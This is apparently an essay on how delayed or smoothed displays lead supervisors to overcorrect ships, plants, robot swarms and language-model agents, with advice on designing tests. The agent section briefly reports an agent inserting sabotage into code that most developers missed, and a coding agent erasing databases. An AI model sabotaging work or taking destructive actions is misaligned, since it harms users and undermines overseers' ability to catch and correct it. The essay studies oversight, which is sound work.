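| Countdown | Time left until the group should settle | Apparently untested |
| Predicted end state | The heading or formation the group will settle into | Walker and colleagues tested predicted positions, but not the end state |
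| Prompt to wait | Advice not to send a command yet | Apparently untested, since the replanning experiments tested prompts to act |

A marker of agreement needs no forecast, but it can mislead if it uses a poor measure. One common measure adds the robots' headings as arrows of length 1 and divides the length of the total by the number of robots, so that 1 means complete agreement. In the five-robot example, this measure reaches 0.96 after ten seconds. A bar showing it would look almost full while the outer robots were still heading 43 degrees apart, so it would be clearer to show that angle.

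If the group splits, each part may agree on its own heading, so the marker should treat each part separately. Brown, Goodrich and colleagues argue in *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction* that supervisors naturally perceive and manage a group through its overall pattern, such as a flock moving one way or a ring of robots circling. Many of these patterns are stable, so the group returns to them after a small disturbance. A display could name the pattern and show whether it is still forming.

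Delay makes the marker appear late. With a delay of ten seconds each way, a command reaches the five robots 10 seconds after it is sent. They come within 5 degrees of it at 38 seconds, and the supervisor sees this at 48 seconds.

A countdown could show the supervisor in advance how long the group will take to settle, but this is hard to predict. The five robots take 28 seconds if they sense only their immediate neighbours and 2 seconds if they all sense one another, and the time can change as they move. It also depends on how a command spreads. In a comparison on Sycara's slides, a command that robots recognised and passed on took 20 iterations, while one that spread only through averaging took 4,000. A countdown based on a typical case could reach zero while the robots still disagreed. People might also treat zero as a signal to send a command even if the group didn't need one, much as the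 operators with the dial tended to stay near the interval they were given.

Before the robots finish settling, a predicted end state would show whether the last command was about right. The prediction has to account for the robots averaging their headings with their neighbours'. Suppose a display instead extends the five robots' headings in straight lines from the moment they receive a command, as Walker and colleagues' predictor did. It will show the outer robots moving 17 metres further apart in the next 20 seconds, but if they keep averaging with the same neighbours, they will move only about 9 metres. A supervisor who sees the larger predicted spread may send another command and restart the disagreement.

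Li and colleagues' experiment shows that supervisors may not use an aid even if it helps with planning. Their 21 participants planned sequences of group behaviours, such as flocking east or drawing together, to steer ten robots past obstacles. Everyone could see the predicted paths, but eleven participants could also ask the computer to choose the behaviours for a set of durations. On average, these eleven used the aid for only a quarter of their sequences. The two groups did not differ significantly in path length or completion time. The aid took up to eight seconds to respond and sometimes seemed not to account for obvious obstacles. Frequent users found shorter paths, but since participants chose how often to use the aid, the frequent users may have been better at the task.

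A prompt to wait is the simplest display to understand, but it should include a reason, such as "headings still 43° apart". Sycara describes an experiment with independent robots in which a panel listing every failed robot helped operators more than a queue that directed them to one robot at a time. Waiting for a group to settle is a different task, but the result offers some support for showing supervisors the state of the group as well as telling them what to do.

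If the computer can calculate the best moment for a command, it could also hold the supervisor's command until then. The list of pending corrections would need to show the command as "held", with its release time, because the supervisor might otherwise see no response from the robots and send it again. An order to stop should always go through immediately, because a robot could hit something while the order is held for the others to agree.

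Another approach is to reduce the harm a premature or mistaken command can do. In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall simulated robots that chose a site the way honeybees choose a nest. A simulated operator, unaware of traps around the best site, kept trying to attract robots to it. The group lost at most 21 percent of its robots when the operator could influence only those already exploring nearby, but at least 80 percent when the operator could also send robots out from the base. However, the weaker control had little effect later in the search, when few robots were still exploring, so an operator with a good reason to redirect the group would also have struggled to do so.

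## Designing the display for supervisors of software agents

A software agent built on a language model takes a goal in words from a person, plans the work, and carries it out by running commands, editing files or using websites. It has no momentum and doesn't have to reach agreement with neighbouring agents, so it can change course as soon as it reads a new instruction. It is hard to supervise because it works fast and can do a lot between display updates.

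### What is late and what is averaged

| Part of the display | How it can differ from the agent's present state |
|---|---|
| Written summary | It describes the state at the last refresh, and writing it takes further time |
| Refreshed log | It lists every action up to the last refresh and none after it |
| Error rate | It averages many past actions, and sometimes several agents |
| Instruction from the supervisor | It appears on the screen as sent, but the agent may not read it until its current step ends |

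Designers combine these parts in different ways. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard for developers who run several coding agents at once. It condenses a log of each agent's events into a short overview, flags the agents that need attention, and provides summaries for developers returning to a task. Magentic-UI, an interface for agents that use a web browser, combines a live view of the browser with a list of actions, regular screenshots and summaries of groups of actions.

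The agent's own view can also be out of date. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes a program that watches the screen while an agent is reasoning. In one test, a colour-matching game, the agent chose the cyan swatch, but the swatches rotated during the 5.8 seconds it took to issue the click. The program discarded the click, which would have landed on orange, and the agent chose again from the current screen. A supervisor's instruction can go out of date in the same way, although the paper is about the agent's perception.

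### A thirty-second summary

Suppose an agent takes 40 actions a minute and its summary refreshes every 30 seconds. Just before a refresh, the state on the screen can be 20 actions old, or 24 if the summary takes six seconds to write. The agent takes another 8 actions while the supervisor spends 12 seconds reading and deciding, and up to 10 more while the instruction waits up to 15 seconds for the current step to end. In the worst case, the agent reads the instruction 42 actions after the state that prompted it.

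In the next table, the agent is supposed to edit file B but starts with file A. For simplicity, we assume the summary takes no time to write.

| Time | What the agent does | Latest summary | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:30 | Edits file A | "Editing file A" | Sees the mistake |
| 0:36 | Fails a test, undoes the edit and starts on file B | "Editing file A" | Types an instruction |
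| 0:45 | Continues with file B | "Editing file A" | Sends "undo that edit" |
| 0:54 | Ends the step, reads the instruction and undoes the edit to file B | "Editing file A" | Waits |
| 1:00 | Reports that it has undone the edit | "Undid the edit" | Assumes that all is well |
| 1:30 | Has nothing left to do | "No files changed" | Sends "now edit file B" |

The supervisor was right about the mistake, but the agent had already corrected it. The supervisor's instruction to fix it removed good work, and the supervisor had to give a second instruction to restore that work. Waiting would have been better, as it is for a robot group with neglect benevolence.

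A more specific instruction would also have prevented the damage. If the supervisor had written "undo the edit to file A", the agent would have found nothing to undo. The software could also attach the time of the summary to each instruction and ask the supervisor to confirm if the file had changed since then. This is the same check that discarded the late click, applied to the supervisor's commands, but nobody seems to have tested it with people.

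An averaged error rate can lead a supervisor to make a second correction after the first has worked. Suppose 5 percent of an agent's actions normally fail, and a fault raises this to 50 percent. The display shows the average over the last 100 actions, which take two and a half minutes. On average, the displayed rate passes 20 percent 34 actions after the fault begins, or 51 seconds.

If the supervisor's correction takes effect after 60 faulty actions, the display shows 32 percent. It still shows 32 percent a minute later, because the 40 actions that have dropped out of the average came from before the fault. The figure takes about 100 seconds to fall below 20 percent, so the supervisor could reasonably think that the correction failed. Showing a second average that restarts at each correction, alongside the existing one, would avoid this problem, although the new figure would be unreliable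 for the first few actions.

Averaging across agents hides which one needs attention. If one agent out of ten fails 60 percent of the time and the others fail 5 percent of the time, the average failure rate is 10.5 percent, and a supervisor who sees only that figure might restrict all ten.

### What overcorrection would look like

A supervisor could overcorrect a software agent in at least three ways. The supervisor might interrupt repeatedly, so that the agent keeps stopping to process new instructions. The supervisor might give conflicting instructions, as happened with file B. Or the supervisor might tighten the agent's permissions after a scare and loosen them when the restrictions become tiresome.

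Extra instructions can help an agent. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested website-navigating agents built on six language models, using simulated updates that added, revised or withdrew a requirement partway through the task. Extra updates generally raised the success rate, but the gains were uneven. The agents often continued with outdated assumptions or gave answers that didn't fit the new goal. A supervisor who sees this may conclude that the agent missed the instruction and send it again in different words.

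Engineering Playbook's *Guiding the Conversation Mid-Task*, an unsigned guide for programmers, is stricter. It advises them to let the agent finish when they disagree only with its tactics, and to make no more than three corrections in a session. The guide gives no data for this limit. The experiment supports its general caution about changing an agent's course, but not the specific limit.

Permissions could swing between strict and loose because people tire of the strict setting. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, requires approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users can turn off every approval prompt, but Anthropic calls that setting unsafe in most situations.

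If each approval takes three seconds, the agent in the example slows from 40 actions a minute to about 13, and the supervisor spends two thirds of the time approving. A supervisor might plausibly turn the prompts off for this reason, then turn them all back on after an accident, but it is hard to find any count of how often this happens.

### What carries over from ships and plants

No published experiment appears to have varied the delay or smoothing of a software agent's display and measured overcorrection. The claim that a late summary causes overcorrection is therefore inferred from evidence on ships, industrial plants and robots.

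Findings that depend only on the feedback loop can be applied fairly safely to supervisors of software agents. People who can't see that a correction is still pending may repeat it, whether they are ordering stock or redirecting an agent. The numerical limits do not carry over, because an instruction in words has no size that can be compared with the size of an error. Unlike a valve, an agent can also misunderstand an instruction.

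Operators of unmanned vehicles tended to stay close to whatever prompting interval they started with, so supervisors of agents might get into the habit of intervening at every refresh. Ship pilots made frequent corrections when they saw exact figures, so supervisors might make more adjustments if they see an error rate of "5.37 percent" than if they see "about 5 percent". Both ideas need testing with agents.

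The closest experiment on delay concerns conversation. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) made people wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for an AI assistant's replies. Their behaviour was largely the same at all three delays. About 27 percent reported noticing a delay at 2 seconds, 66 percent at 9 and 82 percent at 20. Some may have taken the pause for thinking time, and one assumed that a long answer took a while to generate.

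These people had no running process to correct, so the experiment could not produce the kind of mistake shown in the table. But almost a fifth of them did not report a 20-second delay even when asked, so a designer should not count on supervisors to notice that a summary is old.

### How often people interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the best available figures on how often users interrupt agents. In interactive use of Claude Code, users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted about 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9 percent. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops.

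Experienced users also let the agent run without approvals more often, in over 40 percent of sessions by their 750th, compared with roughly 20 percent for users with fewer than 50 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users watch and step in. The rise in interruptions from 5 to 9 percent is therefore poor evidence of overcorrection, and it may also reflect harder tasks.

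Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction; in 17 percent, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much; and in 5 percent, the requirements changed. The 17 percent could include people who stopped a working agent because they could not tell that it was working, and showing the time since its last action would help them. But the group also includes agents that had stalled, and Anthropic does not separate the two.

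None of these figures shows whether an interruption was needed, because Anthropic's usage data has no comparison with how the turn would have ended without it. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) makes this comparison for AI models that supervise other AI agents. It restores a recorded task to the moment of the intervention, then runs it forward several times with the intervention and several times with the agent's original action. An intervention on a task that would have succeeded anyway earns no credit and incurs a fixed penalty.

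The median turn in the data lasted about 45 seconds, so a 30-second summary that started with the turn would refresh only once. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 68 percent of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. At the example's speed, ten actions take 15 seconds. Display delay matters most in long runs, and the longest runs are getting longer. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

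### Waiting, watching and checking

Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Ten often watched the agent for mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing it look in the wrong folder. But most found the agent's running log hard to follow, and watching felt like a waste of time. Eleven switched to other work during waits. They could not predict whether a wait would last seconds or an hour.

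Pu and colleagues then built a side chat that reads the agent's log and answers questions without disturbing the agent. Nothing in the chat reaches the agent unless the user sends it. Sixteen people worked with and without the side chat, and with it they switched away less and noticed gaps in their own instructions, though their mental workload rose. Suggestions that extended many steps ahead were especially hard to interpret, much as the longer prediction line slowed Rouse's air traffic controllers.

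A side chat like this could prevent some overcorrection, because a supervisor can ask "have you finished with file A?" before giving any orders. But the study's main results are about attention and involvement, and don't show whether people made fewer needless corrections.

Developers also do much of their supervision before the agent starts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), 17 experienced developers described setting limits in advance, planning together with the agent, monitoring it as it runs, and reviewing the result. They aimed for efficient oversight and accepted that it would not be perfect. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company, so habits elsewhere may differ. A clear advantage of agreeing limits and plans in advance is that the supervisor can make corrections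 without relying on a delayed display.

Long and colleagues had 16 developers do short coding tasks with software agents, using both the researchers' dashboard and the developers' usual tools. With the dashboard, the developers completed 63 percent more tasks per unit of time and supervised, on average, one more agent at the busiest moment. Fourteen of them preferred it. But neither their sense of control nor their perceived success in redirecting agents improved significantly. The dashboard also included a planning tool, and the experiment did not vary the refresh rate, so the gain can't be attributed to more up-to-date data.

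### The case against a calm display

Fewer refreshes, shorter summaries and longer averages would probably give supervisors less to react to, but these changes can also hide a fast, harmful action. If the agent deletes a customer database two seconds after a refresh, it will perform another 18 actions before the next summary can show the deletion. An averaged error rate might never reveal it, because a completed deletion counts as a success.

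Dhanorkar and colleagues mention real cases, including a coding agent from the company Replit that erased databases. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 percent of the actions on its public interface are irreversible, and gives sending an email to a customer as an example. At that rate, an agent taking 40 actions a minute would take an irreversible one about every three minutes.

Missed faults may also be a bigger problem than overcorrection. In an experiment with 36 programmers (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, *Looks Fine to Me*, 2026), a coding agent sometimes wrote code that passed the automatic checks but had a hidden defect. The programmers left 43 of 71 such defects unresolved, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily identified faulty code when a check failed visibly.

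The effect of a visible failure seemed to wear off quickly. Programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that directly followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between. The 11 cases were from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94 percent failed to detect sabotage that an agent had inserted into their code. Even when a monitor warned them explicitly, 56 percent accepted it. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents generate steps faster than people can review them, and that long use of automation weakens the skills people need to supervise it. Their argument extends Bainbridge's from plant operators to users of agents.

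Researchers have measured how often supervisors of software agents miss faults, but overcorrection by these supervisors is still only a reasonable suspicion. A designer who hides information to reduce interruptions therefore risks more missed faults in order to prevent overcorrection that may not be occurring.

However, a busier display would not have solved the problem in these studies, because the programmers missed defective code that was already on their screens, with no delay. When they did resolve a defect, they had spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task and gone without typing for 62 percent of the time, compared with 5.8 minutes and 43 percent when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during those pauses. There is thus a strong case against a calm display when the danger is a sudden harmful action, but to catch subtle faults a supervisor may need fewer distractions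 and better evidence.

### A stop that does not wait

The usual reply to the objection is to separate stopping from steering and show raw events beside the smoothed state. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, likewise lists halting and modifying an AI system's output as separate interventions.

Stopping and steering need different timing. A steering instruction depends on the details of what the agent is doing, so it can do harm if those details are out of date. It can usually wait for the step to end, and the wait is useful if the supervisor can withdraw the instruction before the agent reads it. In the example with the two files, the supervisor had nine seconds to do so. A stop depends much less on the details and should take effect before the next action. It therefore has to act on the program that carries out the agent's actions,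 because a stop sent to the language model as a message will wait like any other instruction.

A bug report from a user of the coding tool Cursor shows why the two controls should not depend on each other. According to *Actions are no longer interruptable*, the user pressed stop in June 2025, typed more context and pressed enter, and the agent resumed its earlier work without taking the new instruction into account. This is one person's account of one version, but it suggests that the agent should stay stopped until the display shows that it has received the new instruction.

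An immediate stop works well against repeated harm. Suppose the agent starts emailing the wrong customers, sending one email every 1.5 seconds. If a supervisor sees the first email in a live list and stops the agent five seconds later, four emails go out. With only the 30-second summary, 20 could go out.

A stop button cannot prevent a single irreversible action that the software carries out immediately. A supervisor who sees a database deletion at once and presses stop within three seconds prevents the next few actions, but not the deletion. The software has to hold such an action and ask for approval first, which is practical if irreversible actions are rare. In Canale and Soulis's simulated back office, where agents issued refunds and cancelled orders, a task contained an average of 17 points at which a supervisor could intervene before an irreversible action. Asking for approval at all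 of them would bring back approval fatigue, so the designer would have to hold only some actions, such as large refunds, or let the supervisor approve similar actions as a group.

An easy stop could also become a new way to overcorrect, since a nervous supervisor might press it every time a summary looks odd. This does little harm if the agent can resume where it left off, but much more if it has to start again. Some work cannot safely stop halfway, such as a transfer that has withdrawn money from one account but not yet deposited it in another. In that case, the stop should immediately block all new work and either complete or reverse the transfer, and the display should show which it did.

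### Raw events beside the summary

People can't read everything an agent produces. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents that generate about 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, while an adult reads about 5. A minute of output takes six to nine minutes to read. A complete raw log beside the summary would be up to date, but the supervisor would soon fall behind in reading it.

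Mistakes are also easy to miss in long logs. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 people. In the first, participants supervised several browsing tasks at once and found the list of steps wordy and repetitive. They and the agent got 10 of 12 attempts wrong when comparing the price of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium.

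On an easier task, ordering a pizza, the log showed that the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart held only two. A log of what the agent reports can be wrong even when it is raw and current, so the events shown beside the summary should come from the system the agent is acting on, such as the shop's record of the cart.

In the second study, participants checked finished answers with three kinds of summary. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary based on the task's requirements. The third study tested a new interface that showed those requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than with the old interface.

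The evidence only partly supports the raw-events half of the reply. Giving people access to the steps did not make them good at finding faults, and a clearer presentation made some of them more confident when they were wrong. These results may not apply fully to live supervision, since participants in the second study reviewed completed work. Canale and Soulis found that one of the AI models best at diagnosing failures afterwards was the weakest at preventing them live. People may differ from AI models in this respect, but diagnosing failures and preventing them live need to be tested separately.

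A more realistic option is to show a short list of selected events alongside the summary. The list could show deletions, payments, messages to outsiders, failed checks and changes to permissions as soon as they happen, and each line of the summary could link to the events behind it. The list will miss some harmful actions, because nobody can identify them all beforehand and an action that is harmless in one task may be serious in another. The supervisor should still be able to open the full log.

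The averaged error rate can move to a separate page from the controls for steering a single agent. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight from systemic oversight, which uses data collected over days or weeks to decide whether to retrain or redesign a system. Decisions about permissions fit better with systemic oversight. An alarmed supervisor can stop the agent at once and decide about its permissions later from a longer record, with less risk of tightening them and then having to loosen them the next day.

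## Testing a display for overcorrection

To find out whether a display leads people to overcorrect, a designer needs a record of every order they give, what the display showed at the time and the system's actual state. A simulator can log all three. In a working plant, an engineer can estimate the true values afterwards by shifting the displayed values back in time by the measured delay, if the display doesn't also smooth them.

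### An example log

In this invented log, a supervisor is trying to keep the water in a tank at its target level. The display is 20 seconds late, and each order changes the level by the stated amount within ten seconds. The level has been 6 centimetres too high for a long time. Just before the 80-second reading, extra water raises it by 5 centimetres.

| Time, seconds | True error, cm | Error on the display, cm | Order, cm |
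|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | −5 |
| 10 | 1 | 6 | −5 |
| 20 | −4 | 6 | None |
| 30 | −4 | 1 | None |
| 40 | −4 | −4 | +4 |
| 50 | 0 | −4 | None |
| 60 | 0 | −4 | None |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 80 | 5 | 0 | None |
| 90 | 5 | 0 | None |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | None |
| 110 | 5 | 5 | None |
| 120 | 5 | 5 | None |

The designer can compute seven measures from it.

| Measure | How to compute it | Result |
|---|---|---|
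| Overshoot | Largest true error on the far side of the target after a correction | 4 cm |
| Reversals | Orders in the opposite direction to the order before | 1 |
| Number of commands | All orders, whatever their size | 3 |
| Total ordered | Sizes of all orders added together, ignoring direction | 14 cm |
| Time to settle | Time until the true error comes within 1 cm and stays there until the next disturbance | 50 seconds |
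| Harmful interventions | Orders that left a larger error than giving no order would have | 1 |
| Missed interventions | Errors that needed an order and did not get one by a set deadline | 1 |

The level was within 1 centimetre of the target at ten seconds, but the second order moved it out of that range again, so the settling time was 50 seconds. On the display, the error did not settle until 70 seconds. The second error never settled. The designer should record it as "not settled after 40 seconds", because leaving out such failures would make a display look faster the more often people failed with it.

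The single reversal, at 40 seconds, corrected the error caused by the order at 10 seconds. A reversal is therefore a sign that something went wrong earlier, and may itself be the right action. If people use a stick or a wheel, the designer also has to set a minimum movement that counts as a reversal, or a trembling hand will produce dozens of them.

### Finding the harmful and missing orders

The simulator can use a simple version of Canale and Soulis's replay method to decide whether an order did harm. It runs forward twice from the moment of the order, once with the order and once without it. In the example, an order's effect appears on the display 30 seconds after the supervisor gives it, so each run covers 30 seconds with no further orders. The order at 10 seconds increased the error, because with it the level is 4 centimetres below the target by 20 seconds and stays there, while without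 it the level stays 1 centimetre above. The other two orders reduced the error.

The run has to be long enough for the order to take full effect. In the earlier steam generator example, adding water lowers the level for about the first three minutes, so a one-minute run would make a correct order look harmful. If the system has random disturbances, the designer should use the same ones in both runs and repeat the pair with several different sets.

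An order can also turn out badly because of a disturbance nobody could have seen, so the designer should check what the supervisor could have known when giving it. At 10 seconds the display read 6, but the supervisor had already ordered a change of −5, so the expected error was 1 and the second order was avoidable.

To count missed interventions, the designer needs to set a deadline before the test begins. Suppose the deadline is 15 seconds after an error appears on the display. If the second error appears at 100 seconds and the supervisor has done nothing by 115, this is a miss, unless an automatic controller would have removed the error in time. Counting from when the error appears is fair to the supervisor, but it leaves out the display's 20-second delay. A comparison of displays with different delays should therefore also count from the moment the level changed.

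### Fewer commands can mean worse supervision

A supervisor who did nothing in the example would give no commands and cause no reversals, overshoot or harmful interventions, but the level would be 6 centimetres too high until the extra water arrived just before 80 seconds, and 11 centimetres too high after that. Supervisors who do act can also intervene less and still get worse results. Walker and colleagues' participants gave fewer commands with a delay and found fewer targets.

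A test therefore needs some trials in which waiting is right and others in which acting at once is right. Suppose one person does 20 of each kind with two displays.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Needless orders in 20 waiting trials | 6 | 2 |
| Timely orders in 20 acting trials | 18 | 14 |

Display B prevents four needless orders but causes four more misses. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, separates a person's ability to tell the two kinds of trial apart from their willingness to act. The ability is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of acting trials with a timely order, F is the share of waiting trials with a needless one, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. d′ is about 1.8 for both displays: z(0.9) − z(0.3) for display A and z(0.7) − z(0.1) for display B. Display B has therefore made the person more reluctant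 to act without improving their ability to tell when they should. That may still be worthwhile if a needless order does much more harm than a late one, but a designer who counted only commands would have called display B an improvement regardless.

### Counting stick reversals

Sperry Gyroscope Company's *Research in Predictive Instrumentation for Manual Control* (1963) describes an early plan for measuring this, from a project on predicting an aircraft's flight path. Six people with pilot experience were to steer a simulated vehicle directly, bringing it onto a course line before it reached a gate. The vehicle moved forward at constant speed. They would use six displays: the present position alone, a flight director, a predicted path, a predicted path with a director, and two displays that showed the path the vehicle would take if the pilot obeyed the director. One of these last two also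 let the pilot change the director's programme.

Passing through the gate was not enough, because the vehicle might be drifting sideways. With a gate of width w, a forward speed v and a required distance L beyond the gate, a run succeeds if the sideways error e and its rate of change r satisfy two conditions:

|e| ≤ w/2 and |e + rL/v| ≤ w/2

Suppose the gate is 20 metres wide and a vehicle must stay within it for two more seconds. A vehicle 4 metres to the right of centre can drift right at up to 3 metres per second or left at up to 7. The same check on position and speed is useful for supervisors, because a value that is on target at the end of a trial may still be moving past it.

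The plan measured effort by adding up how far the stick was from its centre over the whole run, so 10 degrees held for 20 seconds would count as 200 degree-seconds. It also counted stick reversals, which were to be read alongside the time taken. Some reversal is necessary to stop the sideways movement, and a pilot who steers very gently needs few reversals but may miss the gate.

The planned measure of time ran from the start of a run until the pilot stopped moving the stick, and it included only successful runs. A poor display could therefore appear quick if pilots succeeded with it only on the easiest problems.

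The 1963 document is an interim report with no results. A final report is hard to find, and Warner's 1969 bibliography lists only the interim one. Sperry's work is therefore useful as a guide to what to measure, but it is not evidence that predicted paths reduce reversals.

A later simulator experiment did report stick activity. In *Pilot Performance During a Simulated Standard Instrument Procedure Turn With and Without a Predictor Display* (Kreifeldt and Wempe, 1973), six airline pilots flew a 180-degree turn at constant height in three steady winds. In half the test runs, the display showed the aircraft's predicted path over the ground for the next 30 seconds. The pilots again steered directly.

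With the predicted path, the typical sideways error fell from 286 to 149 feet in still air and from 343 to 143 feet in the strongest crosswind. Kreifeldt and Wempe describe the average decrease as 110 percent because they divided by the smaller error. As a share of the larger error, the decrease is about half. The pilots also held their height better, even though the display didn't predict height. This was probably because they had more attention to spare and made fewer corrections in the turn.

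Stick activity also fell, but it was measured as root-mean-square deflection. A stick held 5 degrees to the left for a minute scores 5 degrees, and so does a stick thrown from 5 degrees left to 5 degrees right every second. The fall therefore suggests calmer steering but doesn't show that there were fewer reversals. Sperry's separate count of reversals is worth copying for this reason.

Kreifeldt and Wempe excluded one of the six pilots from their results. That pilot made several extremely large errors without the predictor and was unusual in other ways. Leaving this pilot out probably made the predictor look less helpful, so it does not undermine the finding, but a designer should write the rules for excluding people before the test.

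### Setting up the test

1. Choose the deciding measure in advance, such as harmful interventions, and a limit on how many more misses the new display may cause. Warner found the choice of measure critical, because two runs with equal scores on one measure can have very different scores on another.
2. Cross the delay with the display. With no delay, the normal delay and the longest expected delay, two displays give six conditions.
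3. Have every participant use all six conditions, in varied order. Six different orders are enough for each condition to come once in every position and once directly after each of the others.
4. Give practice on problems that do not appear in the test, until scores stop improving.
5. Mix waiting and acting trials at random, and make them look alike at the start.
6. Log the true state, the display and every order, and compute the measures with the same program for every condition.
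7. Ask for opinions afterwards, and report them separately from performance.

Testing each display at each delay shows whether a new display helps more as the delay grows or helps by the same amount at every delay. The designer should avoid adding other factors, because each one multiplies the number of runs. Sperry Gyroscope Company calculated that seven factors with three values each would need more than 2,000 runs per person. It avoided this by combining the vehicle's response, the starting error and the starting drift into one factor, the time the vehicle needed to correct the error.

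Practice can change which display performs best, as it did for Neal's quickened marker, so it helps to record the practice runs too. Kreifeldt and Wempe gave each pilot a full day of practice with the predictor and another without it. Sperry's equipment disabled the stick briefly at the start of each run so pilots could assess the situation before acting. Without such a pause, a test may record hasty first orders that the display did not cause.

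In a trial where the operator should wait, a correction could already be on its way, a group of robots could still be converging on a heading, or an automatic controller could be removing an error by itself. The matching trial where the operator should act could start with the same reading, but with a stuck valve or a controller that is making the swings grow. The display has to contain some clue to the difference, such as a list of pending corrections, because otherwise the operator could only guess whether to wait or act.

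Equal numbers of the two kinds give the most information for a fixed number of trials. In most control rooms, though, urgent faults are rare, and people who expect one every few minutes will be unusually alert. The test compares displays fairly, but its miss rate is probably lower than the rate in service.

### How many people

When each participant uses both displays, the effect size d is the average difference between a participant's two scores, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the new display prevents an average of one harmful intervention per session, and the differences have a standard deviation of two, d is 0.5, which researchers usually call a medium effect.

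For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level with an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, the approximate number of people is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

With d = 0.5, this gives 31.4 people. The formula applies when the designer already knows the standard deviation. Estimating it from the same people adds about two, so the test needs 34. With the six orders above, 36 is more convenient because six people can follow each order.

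The experiment by Walker and colleagues had 21 participants. With that many people, a paired comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.64 standard deviations, and just under a 60 percent chance of detecting a medium effect. The display may therefore have a medium effect even if the test finds no significant difference.

Testing whether the display helps more with a delay than without one takes more people. Suppose the display has a medium effect with the delay and none without it. The test compares two differences, each with its own random variation. If those variations are equal and independent, the effect size d falls to about 0.35 and the test needs about 65 people.

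Misses may be too rare for an average to be useful. If 34 people each do five acting trials and nobody misses one, the true miss rate could still be nearly 2 percent, and somewhat higher if a few people are much more likely to miss than the rest. For a fault that could destroy a plant, the designer would need many more acting trials, or a protection system that doesn't rely on the supervisor.

### What official guidance asks

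Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use its *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2020) to judge the physical and functional characteristics of control-room equipment. The guidelines cover display formats, including trend graphs, as well as data quality and how often a display updates. Reviewers can use general principles in an appendix to assess a new format that the detailed guidelines do not identify.

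Each guideline's criterion "is not a requirement", and reviewers may accept a display that departs from it. The NRC's binding rules are in laws, regulations, licences and orders, so the guidelines cannot require a designer to test any display for overcorrection.

Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Advanced Information Systems Design* (2000), part of the research behind the NRC's guidance, warns that a badly designed display may lead operators to take improper actions or omit necessary ones. It adds that displays which appeal to engineers do not necessarily suit the people who run the plant. These points support testing displays with operators and counting harmful and missed interventions separately.

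NRC staff also review an applicant's whole human-factors programme, using the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012). The model's twelve elements include task analysis, the treatment of important human actions, display design and training. An applicant could use the task analysis to find the situations where operators have to wait, and base the waiting trials on them.

The requirements described earlier from the International Maritime Organization's standard for rate-of-turn indicators do not include a test of whether helmsmen overcorrect with the instrument. A designer should test the instrument at both ends of its damping range, because the setting could change how people steer.

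The assessment sheet described earlier requires trainee helmsmen to overshoot by less than five degrees. To test the indicators instead, a designer could have qualified helmsmen make the same turns with each one and count how often they stay within that limit.
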